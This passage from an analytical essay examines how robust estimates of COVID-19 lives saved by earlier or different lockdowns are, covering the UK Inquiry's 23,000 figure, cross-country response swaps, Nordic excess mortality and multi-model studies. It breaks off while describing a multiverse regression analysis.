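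The team then reran the fitted model with lockdown a week earlier. Deaths up to 1 July fell from 48,600 to 25,600, a reduction of 23,000, or 47%. The 95% credible interval for the estimated 25,600 deaths is 15,900 to 38,400. If the 48,600 is treated as known, the reduction is between 10,200 and 32,700 deaths, or 21% to 67%. With lockdown a week later, the model gave 132,800 deaths.

An earlier version, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), put the reduction in deaths at 57%, from 36,700 to 15,700. Between the two versions, the team shortened the time from one infection to the next and added deaths outside hospitals and care homes. The estimated number of lives saved rose by 2,000, while the percentage reduction in deaths fell by ten points.

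The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, a senior member of the team, gave the Inquiry the 48% figure. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he described a lockdown moved from 23 to 16 March and applied the 48% to deaths up to the end of November 2020. The Inquiry applied it to deaths up to 1 July and got its 23,000 by subtraction.

### What a week of doubling implies

If infections double every T days, they grow by a factor of 2^(d/T) in d days. Measures that start d days sooner therefore begin when that many times fewer people are infected. Provided that the measures work equally well on the earlier date and few people are immune, the rest of the wave shrinks in the same proportion:

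reduction = 1 − 2^(−d/T)

Acting a week earlier thus means 75% fewer infections if they double every 3.5 days, and 50% fewer if they double every 7 days.

The main text of the paper gives an R0 of 2.8 but no doubling time. Ferguson's statement gives several estimates for March 2020, based on reported cases and hospital admissions, ranging from 3.7 to 4.2 days. With these doubling times, the formula gives a reduction of 68% to 73%. Ferguson told a parliamentary committee in June 2020 that acting a week earlier might have halved the deaths, and later called this "deliberately conservative" because infections had been doubling about every four days. Yet the model's estimate was also roughly half, which is what the formula would give if infections had doubled every seven and a half days. The upper end of the model's credible interval, 67%, is still slightly below the formula's range.

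Ferguson said the reduction was no larger because the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster after a smaller spring wave. That may be relevant to the figure for the end of November, but the modelled reduction was only 47% even on 1 July, before the autumn wave.

Care homes probably explain more of the gap. They accounted for an estimated 28% of COVID-19 deaths by 1 August. In the model, infections among residents kept rising after the lockdown began, and halving residents' contact with the general population would have made little difference to how many of them died. Knock and colleagues explain that an outbreak is very hard to slow once it is inside a home. Nearly as many residents might therefore have died even if the epidemic outside had been smaller.

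As an extreme case, suppose care-home deaths had stayed the same whatever the date of lockdown, while all other deaths doubled every four days.

| Lockdown | Doubling alone | Care-home deaths unchanged | Imperial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 14,400 | 24,000 | 25,600 |
| A week later | 163,500 | 131,300 | 132,800 |

The last two columns agree closely in both directions, though some of the agreement may be luck. In the earlier version of the model, halving contact with care homes reduced deaths there by 44%. If care homes are the explanation, the headline figure depends heavily on a part of the model that worked badly, because simulated care-home deaths peaked lower and slightly later than real ones.

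### Moving the advice as well as the order

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry stated its finding with varying confidence. In the executive summary, it wrote that "modelling has established" deaths would have been 48% lower. It wrote "Modelling shows" in the *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, and Hallett said "the evidence suggests" in her spoken statement on the *Module 2 Report*. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

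The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, looked into the matter after someone raised it. Its head, Ed Humpherson, wrote to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) said that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the 48% and could mislead the public. He added that the model's assumptions create uncertainty beyond the interval. He did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about when the lockdown should have started.

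Humpherson's second point was that the executive summary attributed the 23,000 to an earlier mandatory lockdown, although the model also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Ferguson had now confirmed this to the regulator, but the published paper had not made it explicit.

The Inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepting that "established" was too definitive and that the summary had not expressed enough of the uncertainty. Connah noted that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" led to an "estimated" 23,000 fewer deaths. The Inquiry promised stricter checks on statistics in its summaries and said it would publish the letter alongside the report. It maintained that a lockdown one week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, a conclusion Hallett had based on all the evidence and not on one model. Connah answered that the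 paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position".

The broad conclusion may well hold, but the confirmation changes what the 23,000 figure measures. In the modelled history, the government issues its advice on 9 March and orders the lockdown on 16 March. The Inquiry says it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. Ferguson calculates that the data available on 11 March missed more than 90% of the COVID-19 patients in hospital. Ministers could have ordered a lockdown on 16 March in response to what they had just learned, but they would have had to issue the advice on 9 March before they learned it. The 23,000 figure is therefore a poor measure of the effect of waiting from 16 to 23 March.

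### Three-quarters fewer, or a third

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, explicitly shifted the dates of both the voluntary measures and the lockdown. They multiplied each day's new confirmed cases by a growth factor to get the next day's, which avoided the assumptions a full epidemic model makes about R0 and how long people stay infectious. The recorded cases suggested three periods. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first, then by 6% a day after the voluntary measures, and fell by 4% a day after the lockdown.

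Starting both sets of measures a week earlier removes a week of 21% daily growth, which multiplies cases by 1.21^7, or 3.8. Their simulations therefore gave 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June. Assuming the ratio of deaths to confirmed cases stayed the same, they estimated about 34,000 fewer deaths. For a start two weeks earlier, they estimated 93% fewer cases and about 43,000 fewer deaths.

The same growth factors give a rough estimate of the effect of moving only the lockdown and leaving the voluntary measures where they were. This removes a week in which cases grew by 6% a day, or 1.5-fold in total, so there would have been about a third fewer cases instead of three-quarters fewer. The answer to the regulator's question about which measures had moved could therefore more than double the estimated reduction.

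These growth periods may not match the policies so neatly. Growth slowed between 20 and 23 March, three to six days after the voluntary measures began, and turned to decline between 3 and 7 April, ten to fourteen days after the lockdown began. The first delay looks too short, because Ferguson puts the average time from infection to hospital admission at about nine days, and most of the cases in this study came from tests of hospital patients and health workers. The people whose test results showed the first slowdown had probably caught the virus before 17 March. Some people may have begun keeping their distance before the government advised it, in which case announcing the measures earlier would not have brought forward all of the slowdown.

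The Columbia University estimate of about 35,000 American lives saved comes from a similar comparison. Arnold and colleagues report that it found 54% fewer US deaths by 3 May 2020 if measures had begun one week earlier, and 89% fewer if they had begun two weeks earlier. By the doubling formula, these figures imply a doubling time of about 6.2 days in the last week before the measures and 3.4 days in the week before that. The epidemic therefore seems to have been slowing already in the last week before the measures, much as in England.

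| Estimate for measures one week earlier | Deaths counted up to | Reduction in deaths | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, Knock and colleagues, first version | 1 July 2020 | 57% | 21,000 |
| England, Knock and colleagues, published version | 1 July 2020 | 47% | 23,000 |
| England, Arnold and colleagues | 1 June 2020 | 74% | 34,000 |
| United States, Columbia University | 3 May 2020 | 54% | 35,000 |

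*Estimating time-dependent contact* modelled the effect of earlier lockdowns on the island of Ireland. In most cases, starting a lockdown one or two weeks earlier clearly reduced hospital admissions over the next 50 days. But people had already been reducing their contacts before the second lockdown, and the effect of starting it a week earlier was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Whether infections were already falling

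Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from daily deaths in England and found that new infections were probably falling before 24 March 2020, even though hospital admissions and deaths kept rising after the lockdown began.

*Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) then rebuilt the Imperial model from its first version and relaxed some of its assumptions. Wood and Wit objected mainly to how the model represented transmission, as straight lines that could change slope only at set policy dates. The original model has no such date between 16 and 23 March, although schools and pubs closed on 20 March, and it also leaves out the information campaign of 4 March and the self-isolation advice of 13 March. A sudden fall in transmission could therefore appear only between 23 and 25 March. They replaced the lines with a flexible curve that could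 bend at any time. This change alone lowered the estimate of R on the eve of lockdown from well above 1 to about 1.

Wood and Wit also corrected two delays used by the Imperial team. The team had used 4.6 days from infection to symptoms, but the study it cited gave an average of 5.5. It had also used an average of 4 days from symptoms to hospital, but its source gave 4 days as the median for women. Wood and Wit used 5.8 and 6.5 days, which lengthened the total delay from 8.6 to 12.3 days and placed the infections behind any given admission nearly four days earlier. With these changes, the estimated R fell below 1 some days before the lockdown.

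A flexible curve has its own weakness, because it can spread a sudden drop over the days on either side. Wood and Wit weakened the smoothing by a factor of four and got similar dates. They also found support in a random survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started. Its results put the peak of infections about nine days before lockdown. The survey dates depend on people's memories, but not on a model of hospitals.

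The published Imperial paper doesn't refer to this work, according to Wood and Wit, although it shortens the time between infections much as they had proposed. In the revised results, R in London was below 1 before the lockdown, and R elsewhere was slightly lower than in the earlier results. The model kept the straight lines and the two delays. Knock and colleagues still concluded that only national lockdown consistently brought R below 1, and reported that other British studies agreed.

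As further evidence for Imperial's case, Ferguson's testimony cites 2,836 newly diagnosed patients in English hospitals in the week of 16 March and 9,117 the following week. If patients were infected nine days earlier, the second group caught the virus between 14 and 20 March, so infections more than tripled in a week and a mid-March peak looks unlikely. Wood and Wit's delay of about twelve days puts those infections between 11 and 17 March, which fits a mid-March peak quite well. Ferguson also reports that Imperial's projections at the end of March overestimated the effect of the 16 March measures and so put the peak in infections too early. The disagreement is over a few days and depends largely on a delay that varied from patient to patient. R was probably already close to 1 when the lockdown began, and below 1 in London.

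Wood and Wit conclude that the lockdown probably did not bring R below 1, though they do not claim it had no effect. They also conclude that the Imperial model cannot support statements about deaths under a different lockdown date. This is a serious objection to the 23,000 figure as the Inquiry's executive summary described it, with only the mandatory lockdown moved. It matters less to the scenario the Imperial team modelled, in which everything that reduced transmission in March happened a week earlier. Infections would then have peaked a week earlier and much lower, whichever measure was responsible.

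The Imperial transmission rate also reflects the weather and people's own caution, as Wood and Wit point out, so shifting it a week earlier shifts those too, and a government could not have moved them all. England's first COVID-19 death was on 5 March, and Italy imposed its national lockdown on 9 March. In the modelled history, people who receive the advice on 9 March react as strongly as they did on 16 March, without the intervening week of news from Italy and from British hospitals. They might have done so, but if they had been less afraid, the benefit of acting earlier could have been smaller.

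### A lockdown that might not have been needed

The Inquiry also said, without putting a number on it, that the lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all" if the government had introduced restrictions sooner, when there were fewer cases.

Some evidence supports the claim that an earlier lockdown could have been shorter. Arnold and colleagues estimate that if both sets of measures had started a week earlier, new cases would have fallen to their actual 1 June level after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69. But their estimate of 34,000 lives saved is based on a lockdown that still lasts until 1 June. If the government had reopened in April, some of the infections avoided in that estimate would have happened, and fewer lives would have been saved.

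Starting early would not by itself have avoided the lockdown, because it reduces the number of people infected but not R. If voluntary measures leave R at 1.2, an early start only postpones when hospitals fill. According to Ferguson, a government that acts sooner can use milder measures without causing more deaths, as long as they bring R below 1. Ferguson says "we will never know" whether advice alone could have done so in Britain. In Sweden, largely voluntary measures reduced contacts almost as much as Denmark's mandatory ones, but took longer to bring R below 1.

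The Inquiry's two claims are therefore hard to reconcile. The 23,000 figure comes from a model in which the measures before 23 March were not enough in most of the country. If so, giving the same advice earlier would probably have delayed the lockdown rather than prevented it. If Wood is right, advice and closures may well have been enough, but then the lockdown may not have been necessary even on 23 March. The Inquiry rejects that conclusion and holds that transmission without the lockdown would have caused an unacceptable loss of life. Both of its claims could still be true if earlier measures had been stronger than the advice of 16 March, or if testing and tracing had coped with a smaller number of cases. The Inquiry would have to specify those measures before anyone could estimate their effect.

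### The deaths after 1 July

According to Ferguson, more than two-thirds of the UK's COVID-19 deaths reported before April 2021 occurred after 1 September 2020. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune. They add that the government could have avoided this by introducing its autumn measures earlier.

They estimate that R was 0.88 halfway through the second lockdown, in November 2020. Without immunity from the first wave, it would have been 1.05, and the epidemic would have kept growing. With half of that immunity, R would have been just below 1, so the same lockdown would barely have reduced infections. But the autumn wave would probably have started from a lower level.

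Ferguson's version of the 48% implies that this second effect was stronger, at least for a while. England had reported more than 66,000 deaths by 2 December, and 48% of that is about 32,000. On that estimate, the number of lives saved would have grown by about 9,000 between July and the end of November. The larger second wave could still have come later, when the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading.

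In a pessimistic scenario, every infection avoided in the spring would have happened in the autumn instead. Some lives would still have been saved, because treatment had improved. The estimated infection fatality rate fell from 1.00% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% at its end, so about a fifth of the 23,000, or nearly 5,000 people, would have survived. If the infections had instead been delayed until vaccines arrived, most of the 23,000 would have lived, and perhaps others too. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on what the government would have done in the autumn after a milder spring. It might have reacted sooner because it had seen an early lockdown work, or later because it had concluded that the virus was less dangerous than people feared.

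A count of COVID-19 deaths also leaves out the restrictions' other effects on health. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that economic shocks shorten lives for years afterwards. They estimate that the UK population lost 9 to 12 million years of life through the widening gap in life expectancy between rich and poor areas after the 2008 financial crisis, while all the COVID-19 restrictions saved at most 3 million. The comparison assumes that the pandemic response would do similar economic damage, and it concerns the whole response, not one week of it. Ferguson holds that acting early costs the economy no more than acting late, because a government that starts sooner can also stop sooner. In spring 2020, that would have been true only if the government had also ended the lockdown earlier.

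## Six countries exchange their responses

A modeller can build a counterfactual by borrowing a neighbouring country's response instead of inventing a policy. In *Evaluating the COVID-19 responses of Belgium, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden*, de Boer, Miura and colleagues (2025) gave each of these five countries and the United Kingdom the responses of the other five. This produced 30 alternative versions of the first wave, from March to the end of June 2020.

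### Moving a fall in R across a border

The method comes from *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* (2021), by Mishra, Scott and colleagues, a team based largely at Imperial College London. It first estimates Rt from each country's daily confirmed deaths. De Boer and colleagues assume that deaths occur about 20 days after infection and that each round of infection takes four days. Unlike in the Imperial model of 11 countries, Rt can fall on any day and for any reason, so the method doesn't require assuming which measures worked.

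R stays at its starting value in each country until 13 March, when governments in the region began to impose strict measures. From that date on, the model takes the proportional fall in R in one country (the donor) and applies it on the same calendar days to another (the recipient):

Rt in recipient = R0 in recipient × (Rt in donor ÷ R0 in donor)

Dutch R fell from 3.7 to 0.9 by the week of 20 March, which is 24% of its starting value. Sweden's R0 was 3.3, so with the Dutch response its R that week would have been about 0.8. Sweden's actual R did not fall below 1 until a week later.

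The table gives confirmed COVID-19 deaths per million by 1 July. Where a country keeps its own response, the figure is the recorded toll, and the other figures are median estimates.

| Response of | In Belgium | In Denmark | In Germany | In the Netherlands | In Sweden | In the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 354 | 54 | 30 | 361 | 62 | 188 |
| Belgium | 840 | 117 | 72 | 850 | 141 | 455 |
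| Denmark | 878 | 105 | 73 | 887 | 133 | 484 |
| UK | 1,076 | 140 | 94 | 1,088 | 176 | 599 |
| Germany | 1,205 | 167 | 108 | 1,221 | 206 | 672 |
| Sweden | 2,556 | 378 | 363 | 2,560 | 546 | 1,752 |

Belgium and the Netherlands are the easiest pair to interpret. Both reached one death per million on 14 March and had an estimated R0 of 3.7. When they exchange responses, each ends up with nearly the other's death toll. The main difference between them was that R fell below 1 a week sooner in the Netherlands.

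The Dutch toll of 361 is probably too low. Excess deaths suggest that the Netherlands missed about 35% of its COVID-19 deaths in the first wave, while Belgium missed none. Correcting for this raises the Dutch toll to about 555. As de Boer and colleagues point out, a constant undercount would not affect the estimate of R. An undercount that grew during March would make the Dutch response look faster than it was, but they respond that Dutch hospital admissions also peaked earlier than Belgian ones.

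### Germany's response in the United Kingdom

Germany had only 108 deaths per million, yet its response would have raised Britain's from 599 to 672. The credible interval runs from 513 to 876, so it is safer to conclude that the German response would have made no clear difference. Even that is surprising, because the response seemed so successful in Germany.

This happens because the model matches the countries by date. The UK reached one death per million on 14 March and Germany on 20 March, so the British epidemic was about six days ahead. Six days is one and a half rounds of infection, enough for infections to grow about 6.5-fold with R at 3.5. The difference in deaths is close to that, with 6.2 times as many in the UK as in Germany under the German response. These dates are too rough a guide to expect such a close match, since the Netherlands passed the same threshold on the same day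 as the UK but has nearly twice as many deaths under most of the responses.

Matching by the stage of the epidemic would give a very different answer. If the UK had followed the German course from 7 March instead of 13 March, the same arithmetic suggests about 100 deaths per million, a reduction of more than four-fifths. So Germany's response looks about as good as Britain's or much better, depending on whether "the same response" means doing what Germany did on the same dates or at the same stage of the epidemic.

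*The lockdown effect* (Born, Dietrich and Müller, 2021), one of the five synthetic control studies of Sweden, matches countries by the stage of their epidemics. It counts days from when each country in the mixture that stands in for a locked-down Sweden passed one recorded infection per million people. In *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy*, the economist Jonas Herby objects that this aligns the epidemics but not what people knew. Governments in March 2020 had little information about infections at home and largely copied their neighbours. Where the virus arrived later, people had also seen more of the crisis abroad and may have become careful at an earlier stage of their own epidemic.

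Europeans were watching the same news at the time, which is a good reason to match responses by date, though date matching is not right for every purpose. A German-style response in Britain on 7 March raises the same doubt as an earlier English lockdown, because people would have had less news from Italy to frighten them. Matching by date avoids that problem but gives Britain a response suited to a much smaller epidemic. Because the virus reached countries at different times, a modeller cannot hold both the stage of the epidemic and the state of the news constant.

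de Boer and colleagues also delayed each country's own response. Three days' delay multiplied deaths by between 1.8 in the UK and 2.4 in Germany. One day's delay multiplied them by 1.1 to 1.3, with intervals that all include no change. Their initial doubling time for the Netherlands, 2.1 days, would imply a factor of 2.7 for three days, compared with the 2.3 they report. The difference may arise because they shifted the recorded deaths and then estimated R again, which can blur a shift of a few days.

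### The same fall or the same R

The results in the table come from transferring the proportional fall in R. The alternative is to transfer R itself, so that the recipient has the donor's R on each day from 13 March. Mishra and colleagues used both approaches, and the choice mattered most for the UK with Denmark's response. Transferring R itself cut British deaths to about a third, while transferring the proportional fall made little difference.

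de Boer and colleagues report that the order of the six responses stays the same when they transfer R itself. The full results, in the preprint that de Boer, Miura and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title, show that this is true only of first and last place.

| Response of | Netherlands, same fall | Netherlands, same R | UK, same fall | UK, same R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 361 | 361 | 188 | 199 |
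| Belgium | 850 | 861 | 455 | 497 |
| Denmark | 887 | 431 | 484 | 240 |
| UK | 1,088 | 1,005 | 599 | 599 |
| Germany | 1,221 | 947 | 672 | 546 |
| Sweden | 2,560 | 1,644 | 1,752 | 1,080 |

Denmark moves ahead of Belgium, and Germany moves ahead of the UK. Germany's response now slightly lowers British deaths, although the interval of 424 to 704 again includes the actual toll. In the Netherlands, the Danish response leads to 1.2 times as many deaths as the Dutch one, instead of 2.5 times.

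The Danish figures change so much because Denmark started with the lowest R0, 3.2. By the week of 20 March its R was about 1, or 31% of the starting value. The same proportional fall in the Netherlands gives 3.7 × 0.31, or about 1.16, so the Dutch epidemic keeps growing while the Danish one has levelled off. Even the small gap between the estimates of R0 for the UK and Germany, 3.6 and 3.5, matters, because a 3% difference in each round of infection compounds to more than 20% over seven rounds, or four weeks.

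Both teams prefer to transfer the proportional fall, because halving everyone's contacts should roughly halve R wherever it starts. The argument is sound, but it requires a reliable estimate of R0, and Mishra and colleagues warn that early deaths are not enough to separate R0 from the number of infections that travellers brought in. London received many infected travellers in early March. If a model counts some of those imported infections as local spread, it overestimates R0, and therefore also overestimates the fall in R when travel stops.

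Some evidence suggests that the Dutch starting value of 3.7 is too high. In *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) put the initial R at 2. They work at the same Dutch public health institute as de Boer, and two of them, Fuminari Miura and Jacco Wallinga, co-wrote both papers. They estimate that Dutch measures roughly halved transmission in the first wave, though with wide uncertainty. In the exchange study, Dutch R falls by 84%, from 3.7 to 0.6.

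Backer and colleagues say their figures are lower than those in other research because they assume that a round of infection takes four days. But de Boer and colleagues also assume four days, so the disagreement between these two papers must have another cause. One possible cause is the data. Backer and colleagues used hospital admissions to estimate R for the period before 1 March, while de Boer and colleagues fitted it to about a week of early deaths. With four-day rounds, an R of 2 means that infections double every four days, which is close to Ferguson's estimates for the UK. A three-day delay would then multiply deaths by about 1.7, and being six days ahead would matter much less than it does in the exchange study.

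### Whether the Dutch would have behaved like Swedes

The "Swedish response" in these models covers everything that lowered R in Sweden, including what Swedes did unprompted. Mishra and colleagues therefore describe each swap as an exchange of both population behaviour and government policy. Surveys and mobile phone data suggest that Swedes' behaviour had caught up with that of the British and Danes by April.

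If the Dutch government had copied Sweden's advice on 13 March, it might not have got the same slow decline. Trust in public institutions is higher in Scandinavia than in the UK, so Mishra and colleagues think it optimistic to assume Britons would follow voluntary advice as Swedes did. About half of Swedish households have one person, compared with about 30% in the UK, which also affects how far the virus can spread among people who stay at home. But the Dutch had a larger outbreak in mid-March than the Swedes and might have become frightened sooner.

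The size of a fall in R may depend on the epidemic as well as the policy. De Boer and colleagues suggest that broad measures may lower R fastest where the virus is spreading most, because when transmission is low, the remaining spread may be in settings that are harder to control. If so, part of the Dutch fall in R that they apply to Sweden resulted from the Dutch outbreak, and Sweden could not have achieved that part by adopting Dutch policy. The estimate of 62 deaths per million for Sweden would then be too low.

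The estimate of 2,560 for the Netherlands with Sweden's response has the opposite problem. It is three times the toll of Belgium, the worst hit of the six, and daily deaths peak at nearly 55 per million instead of 10, yet the simulated Dutch population and government do not react. De Boer and colleagues think a reaction would not have changed the outcome much, because deaths and hospital admissions rise only some time after transmission does. This is fairly convincing for deaths. By the time the extra deaths appeared in April, the Swedish response would already have been bringing R down. But patients reach hospital well before they die, and overcrowded wards in late March would probably have led to stricter rules and more caution. The toll would still have been much higher than 361, because the virus was spreading so fast in mid-March.

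### Sweden with a lockdown

The exchange study by de Boer and colleagues implies that Sweden would have had 76% fewer deaths with Denmark's response and 89% fewer with the Dutch one. Born and colleagues estimated a smaller reduction, 38%, for a nine-week lockdown starting on 15 March. Matching by stage explains little of this gap, because it moves the lockdowns of the countries in their main mixture by at most four days. Born and colleagues estimate Sweden's toll under lockdown from the deaths other countries recorded, whereas de Boer and colleagues start from Sweden's own early epidemic and change only what follows.

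The estimate by Born and colleagues also depends on which countries are available for the mixture. Choosing the mixture to match early infections instead of early deaths raises the reduction to 48%. When matching on early infections, excluding the Netherlands lowers the reduction to 26%, and excluding Finland raises it to 82%. Born and colleagues found that Swedes cut their travel and shopping considerably without a lockdown, but acknowledge that lockdowns elsewhere in Europe may have influenced them. Swedes could have been less careful if no European country had locked down.

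Herby tested this kind of estimate by dividing Sweden into four regions according to the week of their winter school holiday. Stockholm's holiday fell in late February, when many skiers caught the virus in the Alps. None of the regions locked down, but the method estimated a substantial benefit from a lockdown only in the region that includes Stockholm. By the end of the summer, the estimated benefit in the other three had turned negative. *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* concludes that the method's estimates reflect the virus's early arrival in some places rather than the effect of lockdowns.

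The test shows that early infections can distort the national estimate. But if lockdowns work, we should not expect similar effects in all four regions, because a lockdown can prevent many deaths only where many people would otherwise die. In the exchange study, replacing the Dutch response with the Swedish one adds about 2,200 deaths per million in the Netherlands and about 330 in Germany. Herby accepts that a lockdown might have reduced deaths in the Stockholm region.

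### The verdict after three years

The comparisons above end in the summer of 2020, when Sweden looked far worse than its neighbours. *Epidemiological outcomes and policy implementation in the Nordic countries* (Hallberg, Aakjaer and colleagues, 2025) covers all five Nordic countries until April 2022. Sweden had the most COVID-19 deaths per head in the first three waves, but Denmark had the most in the fourth, when Omicron spread. The Danish figure is partly a result of counting anyone who died within 30 days of infection. Hallberg and colleagues conclude that the long-term effect on excess mortality was similar across the five countries.

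*Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) used excess deaths instead, adjusted for age and sex and measured against the 2010–2019 trend. The table gives these deaths per 100,000 people.

| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All three years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 75 | 17 | 25 | 117 (−6 to 240) |
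| Denmark | 1 | 33 | 52 | 86 (−17 to 190) |
| Norway | 6 | 27 | 88 | 121 (0 to 242) |
| Finland | 15 | 45 | 130 | 190 (59 to 321) |

Sweden is clearly the worst of the four in 2020. Over three years it is level with Norway and below Finland, but the intervals are too wide to rank the countries with any confidence.

Lindström (2024), in *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*, objects to judging Sweden by its total excess deaths over the three years. A widely quoted 2023 newspaper report had used such a total to claim that Sweden had the lowest excess mortality in the European Union. By the newspaper's own method, 60% of Sweden's excess deaths occurred in 2020, and 80% of Norway's in 2022. Lindström calculates that if Sweden's deaths had been spread over the years like Norway's, about 7,000 people would have died in 2022 instead of 2020, gaining 14,000 years of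 life. This assumes that all of them would have survived the two extra years, though some were very frail and might not have. Still, a three-year total ignores the years gained by delay because it counts a death in 2020 the same as one in 2022.

The later figures also bear on the estimate that Sweden would have had 62 deaths per million with the Dutch response, which is 484 per million (48 per 100,000) below the actual toll. If all those people had survived until the end of 2022, Sweden's three-year excess would have been about 69 per 100,000, lower than in any of its three neighbours. That is possible, but some of the deaths avoided in the spring would probably have occurred later. The neighbours had almost no excess deaths in 2020 but many in 2022, after they lifted their restrictions and infections spread widely.

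The three-year total is also a poor test of the policy Sweden chose in March 2020, because Sweden did not keep to it. On a strictness scale from 0 to 100, Sweden's measures that month scored 32, compared with 67 in Finland, 72 in Denmark and 76 in Norway. But Hallberg and colleagues found that Sweden's measures were the strictest of the five Nordic countries when averaged over the whole period to April 2022.

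## One question put to many models

In most of the disputes so far, researchers built one model and critics changed an assumption to see how the result changed. Three groups of researchers did this systematically, using many models to answer the same question. One group's main conclusions held under nearly every change it tried. Another ran almost 100,000 analyses and found no pattern in the results. In the third group's experiment, 17 models produced very different numbers, but in most of them the same policy led to the fewest infections.

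### Eight models of the first wave

In *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) asked how much the estimated effect of each restriction depends on the structure of the model. They built six variants of two existing models, one of their own and the one behind the estimate of 3.1 million lives saved in Europe. The data covered nine measures in 41 countries from January to the end of May 2020.

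The effects of the measures multiply in both original models but add up in one variant. In that variant, if schools account for 25% of initial transmission and businesses for 35%, closing either removes its share regardless of what else is closed. Another variant lets each measure have a different effect in each country. Others change how R translates into daily infections, or use only deaths instead of cases and deaths.

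The most important difference between the models was whether they included what Sharma and colleagues call transmission noise, which lets transmission drift from day to day for reasons other than the recorded measures. Without it, a model has to attribute most lasting changes in the epidemic to those measures.

Nobody knows the true effects, so the team tested the models indirectly in two ways. First, it checked how well they predicted the epidemic in six countries left out of the fit, from only the first 14 days of data. Second, it hid one measure at a time and recorded how much the estimates for the others changed. Models with noise did better on both tests, so the team dropped the two without it, including the original European one. It then compared the other six while leaving out countries and changing the assumed delays and the starting R. The experiment had more than 600 test conditions.

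In all the models, closing schools and universities together was among the most effective measures, stay-at-home orders and mask mandates were among the least effective, and stricter limits on gatherings had larger effects. Closing most nonessential businesses was only modestly more effective than closing just the riskiest ones, at least in the models that multiply effects. But two models that differed only in whether they used case data gave substantially different estimates for limiting gatherings to 100 people. No model could separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because countries had closed them at nearly the same time. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to study design, warns of this problem for any policies introduced together.

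The robustness is real, but it partly results from how the models were selected. One of the two tests favoured models whose estimates changed little, so the models that passed were more likely to look stable afterwards. The other test is reassuring because the models with noise also predicted unseen countries better.

Stay-at-home orders ranked low, whereas lockdown cut R by 81% in the European model. These results may describe the same fall in R, divided differently among the measures. The European model had no separate factor for business closures, so its lockdown factor could include their effect.

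### What an estimated effect averages over

Sharma and colleagues also proved what such an estimate means when a measure works better in some places than in others. They considered a simplified model in which the true R is known every day and the effects of the other measures are fixed. The best-fitting factor for a measure is then:

factor = geometric mean of actual R ÷ geometric mean of the R predicted without the measure

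The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Both means cover only the days and countries in which the measure was in force, so the estimate is the measure's average effect on top of whatever else those countries were doing.

Suppose a stay-at-home order on its own would lower R from 3 to 1.2, a cut of 60%. In a country that has already closed its schools and restaurants, the same order lowers R from 1.2 to 1, a cut of 17%. If nine-tenths of the data come from countries with those earlier closures, the formula gives a cut of 23%. If the data are split evenly, it gives 42%. The two estimates differ only because the mix of countries does.

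The second theorem concerns a version of the model that places the noise slightly differently and gives more weight to days when R would have been high without the measure. With the team's assumptions about the time between infections, the even split would give 45% instead of 42%, so the choice makes little difference in this example.

In the real data, countries with a stay-at-home order almost always had several other measures in force. The modest estimate therefore applies to adding an order to other effective measures, or to dropping it while keeping them. It cannot show what would have happened if a government had issued the order but left schools and restaurants open.

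All eight models also assume that, apart from noise, only the recorded measures change R. The noise can absorb voluntary behaviour change if its timing was unrelated to the measures, but otherwise the models count that change as part of the measures' effects. Sharma and colleagues hid measures one by one to test for this kind of error, but they acknowledge that the results would be less stable if some unrecorded influence were stronger than the measures or more closely tied to their timing. Fear in March 2020 could well have been both. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the estimates as causal.

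### A hundred thousand analyses

*Epidemic outcomes following government responses to COVID-19* (Bendavid and Patel, 2024) varied far more analytic choices. It applied a multiverse analysis to daily records of 16 government responses in 181 countries over 2020 and 2021. This method runs every combination of a list of analytic choices and reports all the results. Eran Bendavid had also led the earlier comparison of eight countries with Sweden and South Korea. Chirag Patel had helped to develop a similar method, "vibration of effects", in 2015, according to *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021).

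Each analysis was a regression, a statistical model relating the strictness of a response to a later outcome. The outcomes were cases, infections, COVID-19 deaths and excess deaths, and for some of these the researchers used data from several providers. They also varied the period (early 2020, all of 2020, or both years), the measure of policy, and the lag between policy and outcome (two or four weeks). Some analyses included terms that account for lasting differences between countries. Combining these choices produced 99,736 analyses.

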